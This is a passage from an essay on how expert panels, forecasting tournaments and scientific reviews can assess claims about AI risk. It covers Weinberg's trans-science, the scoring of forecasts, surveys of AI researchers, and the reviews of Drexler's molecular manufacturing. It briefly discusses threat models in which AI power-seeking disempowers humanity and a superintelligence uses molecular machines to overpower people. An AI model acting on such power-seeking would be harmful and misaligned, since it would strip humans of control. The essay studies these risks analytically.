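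Weinberg also gives the example of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers can trace the sequences of failures that would lead to one, combine the known failure rates of the parts, and estimate a chance of something like one in ten million per reactor per year. But they can't prove that they have thought of every way the reactor could fail. Checking the figure by experience would require running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, and even then engineers would expect only one accident. Estimates of the chance of extinction from AI have the same weakness, and they also can't be built from the known failure rates of parts.

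Weinberg gave reasons besides cost why science cannot answer some questions. He thought that social scientists would never predict what one person will do as reliably as physicists predict the path of an object, though President Kennedy had to guess what Premier Khrushchev would do in the Cuban missile crisis. He also included questions of value within science, such as which field deserves more money. A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed questions that science can never answer with those it cannot answer yet. Questions about AI include both kinds. No experiment will show how bad it would be for humanity to lose control of its future, but researchers may yet learn how training shapes a system's goals. A panel that cannot answer a question should say whether science could ever answer it.

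Weinberg wanted scientists to stay in these debates. He thought they should first answer everything that science can answer and then say clearly where their knowledge stops. For instance, every expert would agree that if all the safety rods in a boiling-water reactor failed just as the turbine tripped, a catastrophe would follow unless there was some further protection. The experts disagreed about whether all the rods could ever fail at once, which was the trans-scientific part.

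Weinberg would have used adversarial hearings only for questions science could not answer. Kantrowitz wanted opposing advocates to argue about scientific facts, but Weinberg thought scientists should settle those through experiment and peer criticism. He found cross-examination more useful for the remaining questions because it pushed experts to admit the limits of their knowledge. In a bitter dispute over low doses of radiation, neither side had been quite willing to say that nobody could settle the question.

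### Facts that depend on values

Both men assumed that somebody could separate the scientific part of a dispute from the rest. The philosopher Carl Cranor doubted this in *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions* (1993), at least for chemicals that may cause cancer. By convention, scientists usually count a result as statistically significant only if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. A stricter threshold produces fewer false positives, such as calling a safe chemical dangerous, but more false negatives, such as calling a dangerous chemical safe. The same data can therefore count as a positive or negative result depending on the threshold.

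Which mistake is worse depends on the purpose. Criminal courts take great care not to convict the innocent, while public health agencies worry more about missing a disease. Judges in a science court would have to decide which mistake was worse before they could call a chemical dangerous. Cranor thought that if they refused, they might be able to agree only on the number of tumours in each group of animals, which would be of little use to policymakers. He concluded that science courts had little potential for regulating carcinogens, but left open how far this applied to other technologies.

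A panel on AI would have the same difficulty with a word like "dangerous". Members who fear needless restrictions more than an accident will require more evidence before using it. The panel can reduce the problem by reporting a probability and leaving the sponsor to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The members' values may still affect which studies they trust, but they would not be presenting a decision about acceptable risk as a finding of fact.

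Sheila Jasanoff (1993) argued in *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* that scientists reach agreement partly by negotiation. She drew on sociologists' studies of scientific disputes, including a collection edited by Dorothy Nelkin. Scientists who advise regulators often lack the shared methods and standards of an established field, and they also face deadlines, uncertain data and interested parties who want the evidence read in their favor. An adversarial hearing makes agreement harder because each side has a reason to attack the other's evidence. Jasanoff expected experts to agree sooner if they worked out a common position together.

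Two of the four regulatory cases she compares concern the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In one, an expert panel reviewed sulfites, preservatives that had caused severe allergic reactions and some deaths. The panel first favoured warning labels. After a public meeting with consumer groups, companies and scientists, it decided labels would not protect everyone and recommended banning sulfites on some foods, such as fresh produce in salad bars. The FDA agreed, and the ban met no serious opposition.

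In the other case, three scientists acted as judges of the sweetener aspartame and heard scientific witnesses on both sides. They were fairly good at identifying where the experts disagreed, but they kept the science strictly apart from the decision. When they asked for more tests on whether aspartame caused brain tumours, the FDA overruled them and approved some uses.

Jasanoff regards the sulfites panel as the better model. She may be right for a regulator that needs a rule people will accept, though four cases are not many. But public acceptance of the ban does not show that the panel had the facts right, and a sponsor who wants to know whether a claim is true has less need of a compromise. The aspartame judges, whom she considers less useful, did much of what Shmi's sponsor would want by finding the points of disagreement and saying what evidence was missing.

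### Probabilities without a method

Another objection is that a panel may have no sound way to produce the probabilities it is asked for. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of other drivers, but nobody has records of other species that built a superintelligence. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these is strong evidence about whether people will lose control of such a system. Another way is to calculate the risk from a theory. This works fairly well for asteroids, since astronomers have seen thousands of small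 impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. Calculations for AI often start by assuming that it will need about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption has nothing to do with whether people will lose control of it.

That leaves personal judgment. A forecaster might defend theirs by pointing to a good record on other questions, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such a record shows almost nothing about very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, while the other does the same except that they never go below 1%, so they give 1% to an event whose real chance is one in a million.

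The second forecaster is worse, but the difference barely shows in the scores. Let ε be the 1% floor, which affects only a fraction ε of the events. The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Under this score, the floor adds a loss of about ε on each affected event, so the average loss per forecast is about ε². Random variation in the average score shrinks only as 1/√N, where N is the number of forecasts, so detecting the difference takes around 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million, forecasts. Under the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, the average loss is about ε³ and N rises to about a trillion.

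This is a strong argument against trusting someone's 1% estimate just because they predict elections well, but it is weaker against larger probabilities. If one expert says 40% and another says 1%, they probably disagree about something more specific than how to treat tiny risks, and a panel can ask them what it is.

The essay is also narrower than its title may suggest. It objects to using these numbers in public policy, where a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can accept. It allows that forecasts may help private decision makers, which would include Shmi's sponsor. It calls for every forecast to come with its method and evidence, which a good panel report would provide. It also describes forecasts of AI milestones as useful if the milestones are well defined.

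Readers raised two good objections beneath the essay. One was that the authors confidently say restrictions on AI are likely to increase existential risk, a claim that is no easier to support than the forecasts they reject. The other was that the probability of a disaster depends on the precautions people take. Forecasters can estimate the risk from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. Any panel would therefore have to say what precautions it was assuming.

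### Checking part of an argument

Narayanan and Kapoor have since begun to test one of the steps in the case for AI risk. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compared AI to electricity and the internet and opposed treating it as a potentially superintelligent separate species. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now describe advanced AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, although they still think human institutions will set the pace of social change. They also take seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research.

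To look for early signs of it, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents open-ended research to do and had experts review the resulting papers. The reviewers rejected them unambiguously. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with better models, as they should, because a new generation of agents could overturn the result within months. The test is close to the jury that Shulman proposed for MIRI's workshops, with AI agents in place of MIRI's researchers. The reviewers could judge whether a paper was good without a theory of superintelligence or a probability of extinction.

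The best reply to the objection that AI risk lies beyond science is that experts can examine parts of a risk argument, even though its conclusion may be one nobody can test. Some of its steps are ordinary questions about what AI systems can do and how they behave. Experts can study those and leave the rest open, much as Weinberg advised for reactors.

A panel that can judge only some of an argument's premises can still limit how probable its conclusion is. When an argument needs every premise to be true, the whole can't be more probable than its least probable premise. The superforecasters gave Carlsmith's fifth premise, that AI systems' power-seeking would grow until it disempowered nearly all of humanity, a 5% chance if the earlier premises held. A panel with good grounds for that figure could put the whole argument at 5% or less without judging the other premises. Strong support for one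 premise would not establish the conclusion, because the others would remain as doubtful as before. The 5% limit would also apply only to the route Carlsmith describes, since AI could cause a catastrophe in ways his six premises leave out.

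## The case for scoring forecasts instead

Good Judgment asked superforecasters about Carlsmith's premises because they had predicted other events well, whether or not they knew much about AI. Some people would likewise consult those who have predicted well in the past instead of convening an expert panel, because eminent scientists and persuasive arguments can be wrong.

### Tetlock's experts and Hanson's bets

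In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going and what would happen next. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) asks what the word "expert" meant if these analysts could differ this much. Tetlock then spent almost twenty years collecting forecasts from people who earned their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics.

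Philip Tetlock scored the forecasts of 284 experts and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The average expert did little better than chance and worse than simple rules that projected recent trends forward. Specialists had almost no advantage over other well-informed people, and the experts who appeared most often in the media were, if anything, less accurate. The better forecasters drew on many ideas and changed their minds easily, while the worse ones fitted every event into one big theory. In 2011 an American intelligence agency began a forecasting tournament, and Tetlock's team called the best 2% or so of its volunteers superforecasters. Most of them stayed near the top the following year, which luck alone would not explain.

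These results should worry a sponsor who plans to choose a panel by reputation. But Tetlock asked experts to forecast events such as elections and wars, which is a different job from a physicist's checking whether a machine would break a known law of physics. Tetlock's findings count most against experts who predict when something will happen.

In *Could Gambling Save Science?* (1995), the economist Robin Hanson proposed betting markets in which people trade tickets that pay, say, $1 if a scientific claim turns out to be true. A ticket price of 30 cents implies about a 30% chance that the claim is true. Anyone who thinks the experts are wrong to doubt a claim can buy tickets cheaply and profit if it proves true, without first persuading a journal editor or a funder. This would partly answer Yudkowsky's complaint that academics dismiss claims they haven't studied, because MIRI's supporters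 could win money from academics who bet against claims that turned out to be true.

A betting market only postpones the need for competent judges, because somebody still has to decide who has won. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, add that a bet on AGI may tie up the stake for decades, and that a rich trader with an interest in AI companies could move the price when few others are trading. The market also has to specify an event that anyone can check. Such an event is usually easier to achieve than what most people mean by AGI, so market dates are probably too early.

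### How to keep score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. Each forecast is a probability *p* between 0 and 1, and the outcome *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is (*p* − *o*)², averaged over all forecasts, and lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that on the day before the Iowa election, superforecasters gave the Democrat, Josh Turek, a 52% chance of winning, while traders on the betting site Polymarket gave him 43%. Turek won, so the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.52)² = 0.23 and Polymarket scored (1 − 0.43)² = 0.32, where lower is better. If he had lost, the scores would have been 0.27 and 0.18, and Polymarket would have looked better, so one race is little evidence of skill. Over 16 races,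 the superforecasters averaged 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, assuming that the Democrat also won in Alaska, where the count was unfinished. That is still a small sample, and the company was scoring its own forecasters.

Forecasters also do best under this score by reporting the probability they believe. If someone believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, their expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*. So a pundit who exaggerates to get noticed should expect a worse score than they would get by being honest.

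Roger Cooke, a mathematician, uses experts' accuracy on test questions to decide how much each expert's opinion should count. In his classical model, described in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), experts answer these test questions as well as the real ones. The organisers know the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each unknown quantity, an expert gives low, middle and high figures, which they think have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being above the true value. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will be below the low figure, 45% between the low and middle figures, 45% between the middle and high figures, and 5% above the high figure.

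Suppose three experts, Ada, Ben and Clara, each answer 20 test questions. Ideally, the four parts would contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers, respectively.

| | Ada | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers in each part | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 5, 5, 4, 6 | 2, 8, 8, 2 |
| Calibration | 0.97 | 0.00001 | 0.62 |
| Information | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Calibration × information | 0.49 | 0.00003 | 0.93 |
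| Final weight | 34% | 0% | 66% |

An expert's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, miss the ideal pattern by at least as much as this expert did. Cooke measures the miss as *I* = Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), where *s* is the share of answers that fell into each part and *p* is the ideal share. With *N* questions, he compares 2*NI* with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. For Clara, *I* is 0.044 and 2*NI* is 1.78, and a perfectly calibrated expert would miss by at least as much 62% of the time.

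Information measures how narrow an expert's ranges are compared with an even spread over all plausible values. Ben's were the narrowest, but 11 of the 20 true answers fell outside them when only two should have, so he gets no weight. Ada was slightly better calibrated than Clara, but her ranges were so wide that she told the organisers less. Now suppose the answers of Ada, Ben and Clara imply a 20%, 90% and 50% chance, respectively, that an AI milestone arrives by 2035. A simple average would be 53%, while Cooke's weights give 40%.

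In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) tested the method on 33 professional studies. They set the weights using some of the test questions and checked them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the studies. This is good evidence that the method works when the test questions resemble the real ones. Organisers of AI panels can easily write test questions about chip prices or benchmark scores, but they have no past cases of people losing control of a superintelligence to base questions on.

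Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock (2021) proposed reciprocal scoring as a way to reward forecasters when the outcome is too far off to wait for. Each forecaster predicts the median answer that another group of skilled forecasters will give to the same question, and earns more the closer the prediction is. A forecaster who expects the other group to reason well therefore has an incentive to look for the right answer. On questions whose outcomes became known, forecasters rewarded this way were about as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the outcome.

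The weakness is that both groups may share a mistake. A forecaster who privately puts the risk of extinction at 20% but expects everyone else to say 1% should answer 1% to earn the reward. The sponsor would then see close agreement and never learn about the dissent.

### Surveys that nobody scored

The best-known surveys of AI researchers used none of these tools. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported the survey of highly cited authors that Shulman had mentioned in 2013. Müller and Bostrom asked when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Twenty-nine of the 100 most-cited authors replied, and their median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance were 2024, 2050 and 2070.

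Müller and Bostrom questioned three other groups, including people who had attended conferences on AGI in Oxford. About 65% of the conference-goers replied, and on average they gave a 24% chance that such machines would lead to an existential catastrophe, compared with 8% from the most-cited authors. The conference-goers had chosen to attend an event about AGI and knew who was asking. The survey's overall figure of 18% therefore depends heavily on the choice of groups and on who replied.

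Ten years later, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, 15% of those contacted. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For other respondents, who were asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Since a job consists of tasks, the two dates ought to be close, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the 69-year gap.

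The answers also depended on the form of the question. Some respondents named the year by which they thought machines had a 50% chance of being able to do every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their combined answers put the 50% point 34 years away. The published date of 2047 gives the two sets of answers equal weight. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts also have to choose a curve to fit each person's answers and a method of combining the curves.

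A sponsor could still learn from this survey that the field was divided and that opinion was changing. Only a year earlier, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task had been 2060. But Grace and colleagues cite Tetlock's work and warn that their respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting. No respondent had a forecasting score that would help a reader decide whom to believe.

### A panel with a scoreboard

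The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, is trying to score forecasts about AI. In June 2025 it started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer new questions every month and give written reasons. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* lists more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Many questions are about the next year or two, so the institute can find out fairly soon who was right.

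In the first three rounds, the professions gave much the same answers. When the institute compared them in pairs on each question, only 7.8% of the differences were statistically significant, and about 5% would be significant by chance. People within the same profession disagreed widely. The most confident quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. The least confident quarter gave 30% or less. A sponsor who balances a panel by profession may therefore still end up with members who all think alike.

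In one early question, the institute asked experts what share of panelists would decide in 2030 that the world most resembled a "rapid progress" scenario, and the average expert said 23%. The institute mistakenly reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers objected that a vote share is not a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The institute then corrected its report.

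LEAP's AGI date needs the same care. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all useful non-physical tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and the median date if they did was 2050. Together these figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, and the event being forecast is again a vote by the panel.

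The next round, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave AI a 2% chance of causing one by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. These two estimates are more useful to a sponsor than a single figure because they show how much of the expected danger depends on the speed of progress, but nobody will be able to score either of them for decades.

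### How the early forecasts have fared

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panelist, compared recent forecasts with events. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, while experts had underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. The table combines Todd's figures with the institute's own for METR's time horizon, which here means the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time.

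| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours (experts) and 3.5 hours (superforecasters) by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
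| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Panelists were still answering the time-horizon question when METR published the new result, which was double the starting figure of 1.5 hours. The unscored surveys did no better. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027.

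Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and he had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so his tally is not neutral. He does say where forecasters were right, for instance in expecting no large effect yet on employment or economic growth. But the misses on AI's abilities are large and in the same direction. The superforecasters had the best general forecasting record, so these misses weaken the case for simply deferring to the people with the best record.

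The tally also shows how scoring can help forecasters correct their mistakes. Todd found that he had mistakenly set his forecasts halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He had corrected this by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved. The superforecasters' views changed too. In the first rounds they tended to expect slightly less progress than the experts, but by spring 2026 they expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected.

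A detailed scenario can be scored too. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described how AI might reach superintelligence within three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, and later raised this to about 75%. Their predictions were too fast, but many of the panel's forecasts were too slow by a wider margin. A sponsor who excluded Lifland and Kokotajlo as partisans would have lost some of the better forecasts.

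### From months to decades

Most evidence of forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve soon. Good Judgment, for example, made its Senate forecasts one day before the vote. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions, with horizons from hours to years. The combined forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

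Tetlock is cautious about longer periods. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner wrote that his experts' accuracy had declined towards chance about five years out. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), he and other colleagues checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. So some long-range skill is possible, and knowledge of the subject sometimes helps. But the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, unlike AI.

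Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Better evidence will come when the questions for 2030 resolve, though 2070 will still be 40 years away. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, it will then be able to test whether the people who did well over a few years also do well over eight, and whether they hold different views about extinction.

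AI may make short-term forecasts easy to obtain before then. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. Researchers don't yet know how quickly this skill declines on other kinds of questions, such as what would happen if a government adopted some policy. Sponsors often ask questions of that kind because they want to know what difference their money would make. Sarma and colleagues raise the same problem with forecasts for governments, since an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether any particular action would change that chance.

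Unprecedented events pose a further difficulty that more forecasting practice may not fix. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain that the method engineers use for reactor accidents works badly for general-purpose AI because nobody can list the AI's failures in advance. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but researchers have not agreed on what that is.

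One proposal is to use a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which each event's probability depends on the events before it. Jackson and colleagues note that experts find it hard to supply well-calibrated numbers for such a network. Part of the difficulty is that an event with five possible causes, each present or absent, needs 32 separate probabilities, one for every combination. Cooke's test questions could expose an expert who is overconfident in general, but most of the 32 combinations would have no past cases to test anyone on.

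A good forecasting record should therefore count for a lot in predicting what AI will be able to do next year, and for much less in predicting whether people will still be in control in 2070. For the distant question, a sponsor can ask rival experts what their views imply about the next two years and score those predictions. Someone who expects AI to automate its own research soon should expect different results by 2028 from someone who thinks progress is about to stall. The scores would show whose view of AI had already led to wrong predictions, though they would not settle who is right about 2070.

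## Can feasibility be judged apart from timing? The reviews of molecular manufacturing

If experts say that a machine is possible but not when it will exist, no event will prove them wrong, so a sponsor has to rely on their reading of the physics and any existing experiments. Molecular manufacturing, which scientific bodies in Britain and the United States reviewed in 2004 and 2006, is one of the best tests of whether such a verdict is useful.

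### What Drexler claimed

Drexler made his case in two books. *Engines of Creation*, the popular one, tried to estimate the outer limits of what future machines could build. *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT, made a narrower case and supported it with calculations. He explained the difference in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015) and complained that people sometimes take an objection to one book as an objection to the other.

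The later book describes a factory that could sit on a desk. It takes in simple molecules made of common elements such as carbon and silicon. Inside, tiny devices bind the molecules, carry them along conveyors and bring them together so that they react at chosen positions. Larger devices join the small pieces into bigger ones until the product is large enough to pick up. A data file controls the process, as in a 3D printer.

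*Nanosystems* opens with a list of 13 capabilities, which Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) reproduces. A device would place molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, less than the width of most atoms, and perform more than a million operations a second. A factory of such devices would build a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. It could double its own equipment in the same time, so one factory could become about 400 within a day.

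A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each operation adds one atom, a device performing a million operations a second adds 10¹⁰ atoms in 10,000 seconds. To build a kilogram in that time, the factory needs about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices. No human workforce could assemble that many, so the machines have to make each other and almost never make errors.

One item on the list was wrong by a factor of a billion. The book gave the strength of its materials as 5 × 10¹⁰ gigapascals, and Drexler later told Open Philanthropy that this was a typographical error for pascals. A panel could catch a mistake like that in minutes, but it would find it harder to judge whether the devices would work at all.

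Drexler warned of dangers from both molecular machines and AI. Yudkowsky and others have since used such machines to explain how a superintelligent AI with no army or factories of its own could overpower people. In that argument, whether the machines are feasible matters much more than when people could build them without AI. A finding that people need another fifty years of research would offer little reassurance if the AI would do the research itself. If reviewers showed that the machines can't work, that would rule out this route to catastrophe, though not the others.

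### The argument with Smalley

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University. In 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that such fingers would be too fat and too sticky to do it. Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, introduced four letters in which Smalley and Drexler debated this.

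Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would hold whole molecules and bring them together, and the atoms inside each molecule would stay bonded to their neighbours. Smalley welcomed this as progress, since they now agreed that one kind of assembler could not work. He then asked what would do the job instead. He argued that something like an enzyme would need water, and that a machine that works in water can't make silicon, steel or most of the other materials that modern technology depends on.

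Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes, and that holding molecules in position would prevent most unwanted reactions, because molecules that never meet can't react. He wrote that with well-chosen ingredients, the machines could carry out about a million steps a second as reliably as a computer switches its circuits. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very short list of reactions would work reliably.

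Drexler and Smalley had narrowed their dispute from whether assemblers are possible to how many reactions a machine can guide reliably. A panel of chemists could usefully have examined that question, and a laboratory could have tested it. But Smalley ended the exchange by telling Drexler that he was living in "a pretend world", and there was no referee of the kind Mazur wanted to record what they had agreed.

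Drexler asked twice in these letters for an independent scientific review. *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing*, a RAND Corporation study by Nelson and Shipbaugh, had already suggested that a careful and objective assessment would be useful. Drexler also reminded Smalley of Smalley's own remark that scientists who call something possible probably underestimate how long it will take, while those who call it impossible are probably wrong. By that rule, Smalley should have been less sure of his verdict.

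### What Congress asked

Two days after the letters appeared, a new US law ordered a review by the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academy of Sciences, "to determine the technical feasibility of molecular self-assembly" for making materials and devices. The law did not require an estimate of when this might be achieved. It also did not cover Drexler's proposal, which was to use machines to put molecules in place. In self-assembly, molecules jostle until they settle into a stable arrangement, as water molecules do when they form ice.

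The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) names the 23 members of its committee. The chair was an expert on metal alloys, and the members included physicists and chemists but also lawyers, an economist and several business executives. Judging feasibility was a small part of their work. They also had to evaluate a federal research programme that spent about $1.1 billion a year, and to consider how to develop nanotechnology responsibly. Congress's list of topics for the last task included the use of nanotechnology in developing AI. The committee declined to assess it, calling such topics "premature and speculative at best".

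The committee held its workshop on feasibility in Washington on 9–11 February 2005. Drexler spoke twice, and four other speakers came from organisations devoted or closely linked to molecular manufacturing. The committee also heard experimenters such as Don Eigler of IBM and Ned Seeman of New York University. But the list of participants does not include Smalley, or Richard Jones and Philip Moriarty, two British physicists who made detailed technical criticisms of Drexler's ideas around that time. A science court would have included an advocate for the critics' side.

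### What the committee found

The committee first split Congress's question into one about materials and one about devices. The National Research Council's chapter on feasibility, *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), explains that a device has separate working parts and a material doesn't, so a brass door lock is a device and a lump of brass is a material. The committee found that self-assembly was feasible for both, since manufacturers already used it to make membranes and simple medical sensors. This answered Congress's question but didn't address nanofactories, so the committee also considered the broader question of whether manufacturing systems could build complex products with molecular precision.

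It explained that simple self-assembly would not be enough because it has no way to correct errors. Suppose each part independently has a small chance ε of going in wrong. The chance that an object with *N* parts comes out perfect is then (1 − ε)^*N*, or roughly e^(−*N*ε). If one part in a million goes wrong, an object with a million parts comes out perfect about 37% of the time, but one with ten million parts does so only about once in 22,000 tries. Cells and factories avoid this problem by sorting and purifying parts before the next stage, and any nanofactory would need to do something similar.

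The committee accepted that Drexler's calculations used established science and identified no specific mistake in them. But it found them hard to evaluate because nobody had experimentally demonstrated many of the key ideas. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable if it existed, without showing how to build it.

The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovski's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket and to current studies of space elevators. These comparisons suggest very different futures for Drexler's work, since the first satellite reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovski's paper, while nobody has built a space elevator. A panel in 1903 could have checked Tsiolkovski's equations and still had little idea whether a rocket would reach space in ten years or two hundred.

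The committee's main conclusion was that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions such machines could eventually carry out, or their error rates, speed and energy efficiency. Drexler had tried to calculate these quantities, and his case depends on them. So the committee declined to say how well the machines could ever work, as well as declining to give a date. It also thought nobody could reliably predict the best research path.

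The committee was bolder about lithography, the method chipmakers use to print circuits. Researchers had already patterned surfaces one atom at a time in slow and difficult experiments, and the committee saw "no fundamental physical barrier" to lithography at that scale. Factories were then making features 90 nanometres wide. The committee calculated that if manufacturers kept halving that size every five years, they would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years, since eight halvings take 90 nanometres down to about 0.35. It warned that many unpredictable things could change this.

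The committee had grounds for calling atomic lithography feasible, from the experiments, and a way to estimate a date, from the industry's record. It had neither for nanofactories, and it gave no firm answer on their feasibility or timing. Their feasibility was hard to judge even apart from timing.

The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory. It suggested that scientists identify the critical early experiments, design small proof-of-principle studies that would be immediately useful, and look for directions that biochemists were not already pursuing. It did not name a particular experiment or say what result would change its mind.

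### Britain's shorter answer

The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, had been much more dismissive in a 2004 report with the Royal Academy of Engineering. Open Philanthropy quotes the report as saying there was "no evidence of the possibility of such nanoscale machines" in peer-reviewed journals, and notes that it saw no mainstream interest in developing them. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reports that many participants at a workshop for the study thought self-replicating "nanorobots" were probably physically impossible.

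This was a thin review. Open Philanthropy found that only two pages dealt with the subject, and that they cited the letters between Drexler and Smalley, one paper that Drexler had co-written and the opinion of the Harvard chemist George Whitesides, who later reviewed a draft of the American report too. The pages also seemed to be more about the machines in *Engines of Creation*, which could make almost anything, than about the limited factories in *Nanosystems*. In his first letter to Smalley, Drexler had cited a 1995 article from the Royal Society's own journal, *Philosophical Transactions*. The Royal Society may have meant that calculations are not evidence, but it would have been more helpful to say so and explain why.

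### One chapter, several verdicts

Readers of the American review disagreed about what the committee had decided. In his 2013 reply to Yudkowsky, Shulman said that the panel had called nanotechnology possible, with no decisive physical or chemical arguments against it. Open Philanthropy called the review inconclusive. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* presented it as a call for experiments. Drexler, who co-founded that institute, told Beckstead (2014) in *A conversation with Eric Drexler on October 8th, 2014* that the committee had found no fundamental problems with his analysis but had said that such analysis could not be conclusive.

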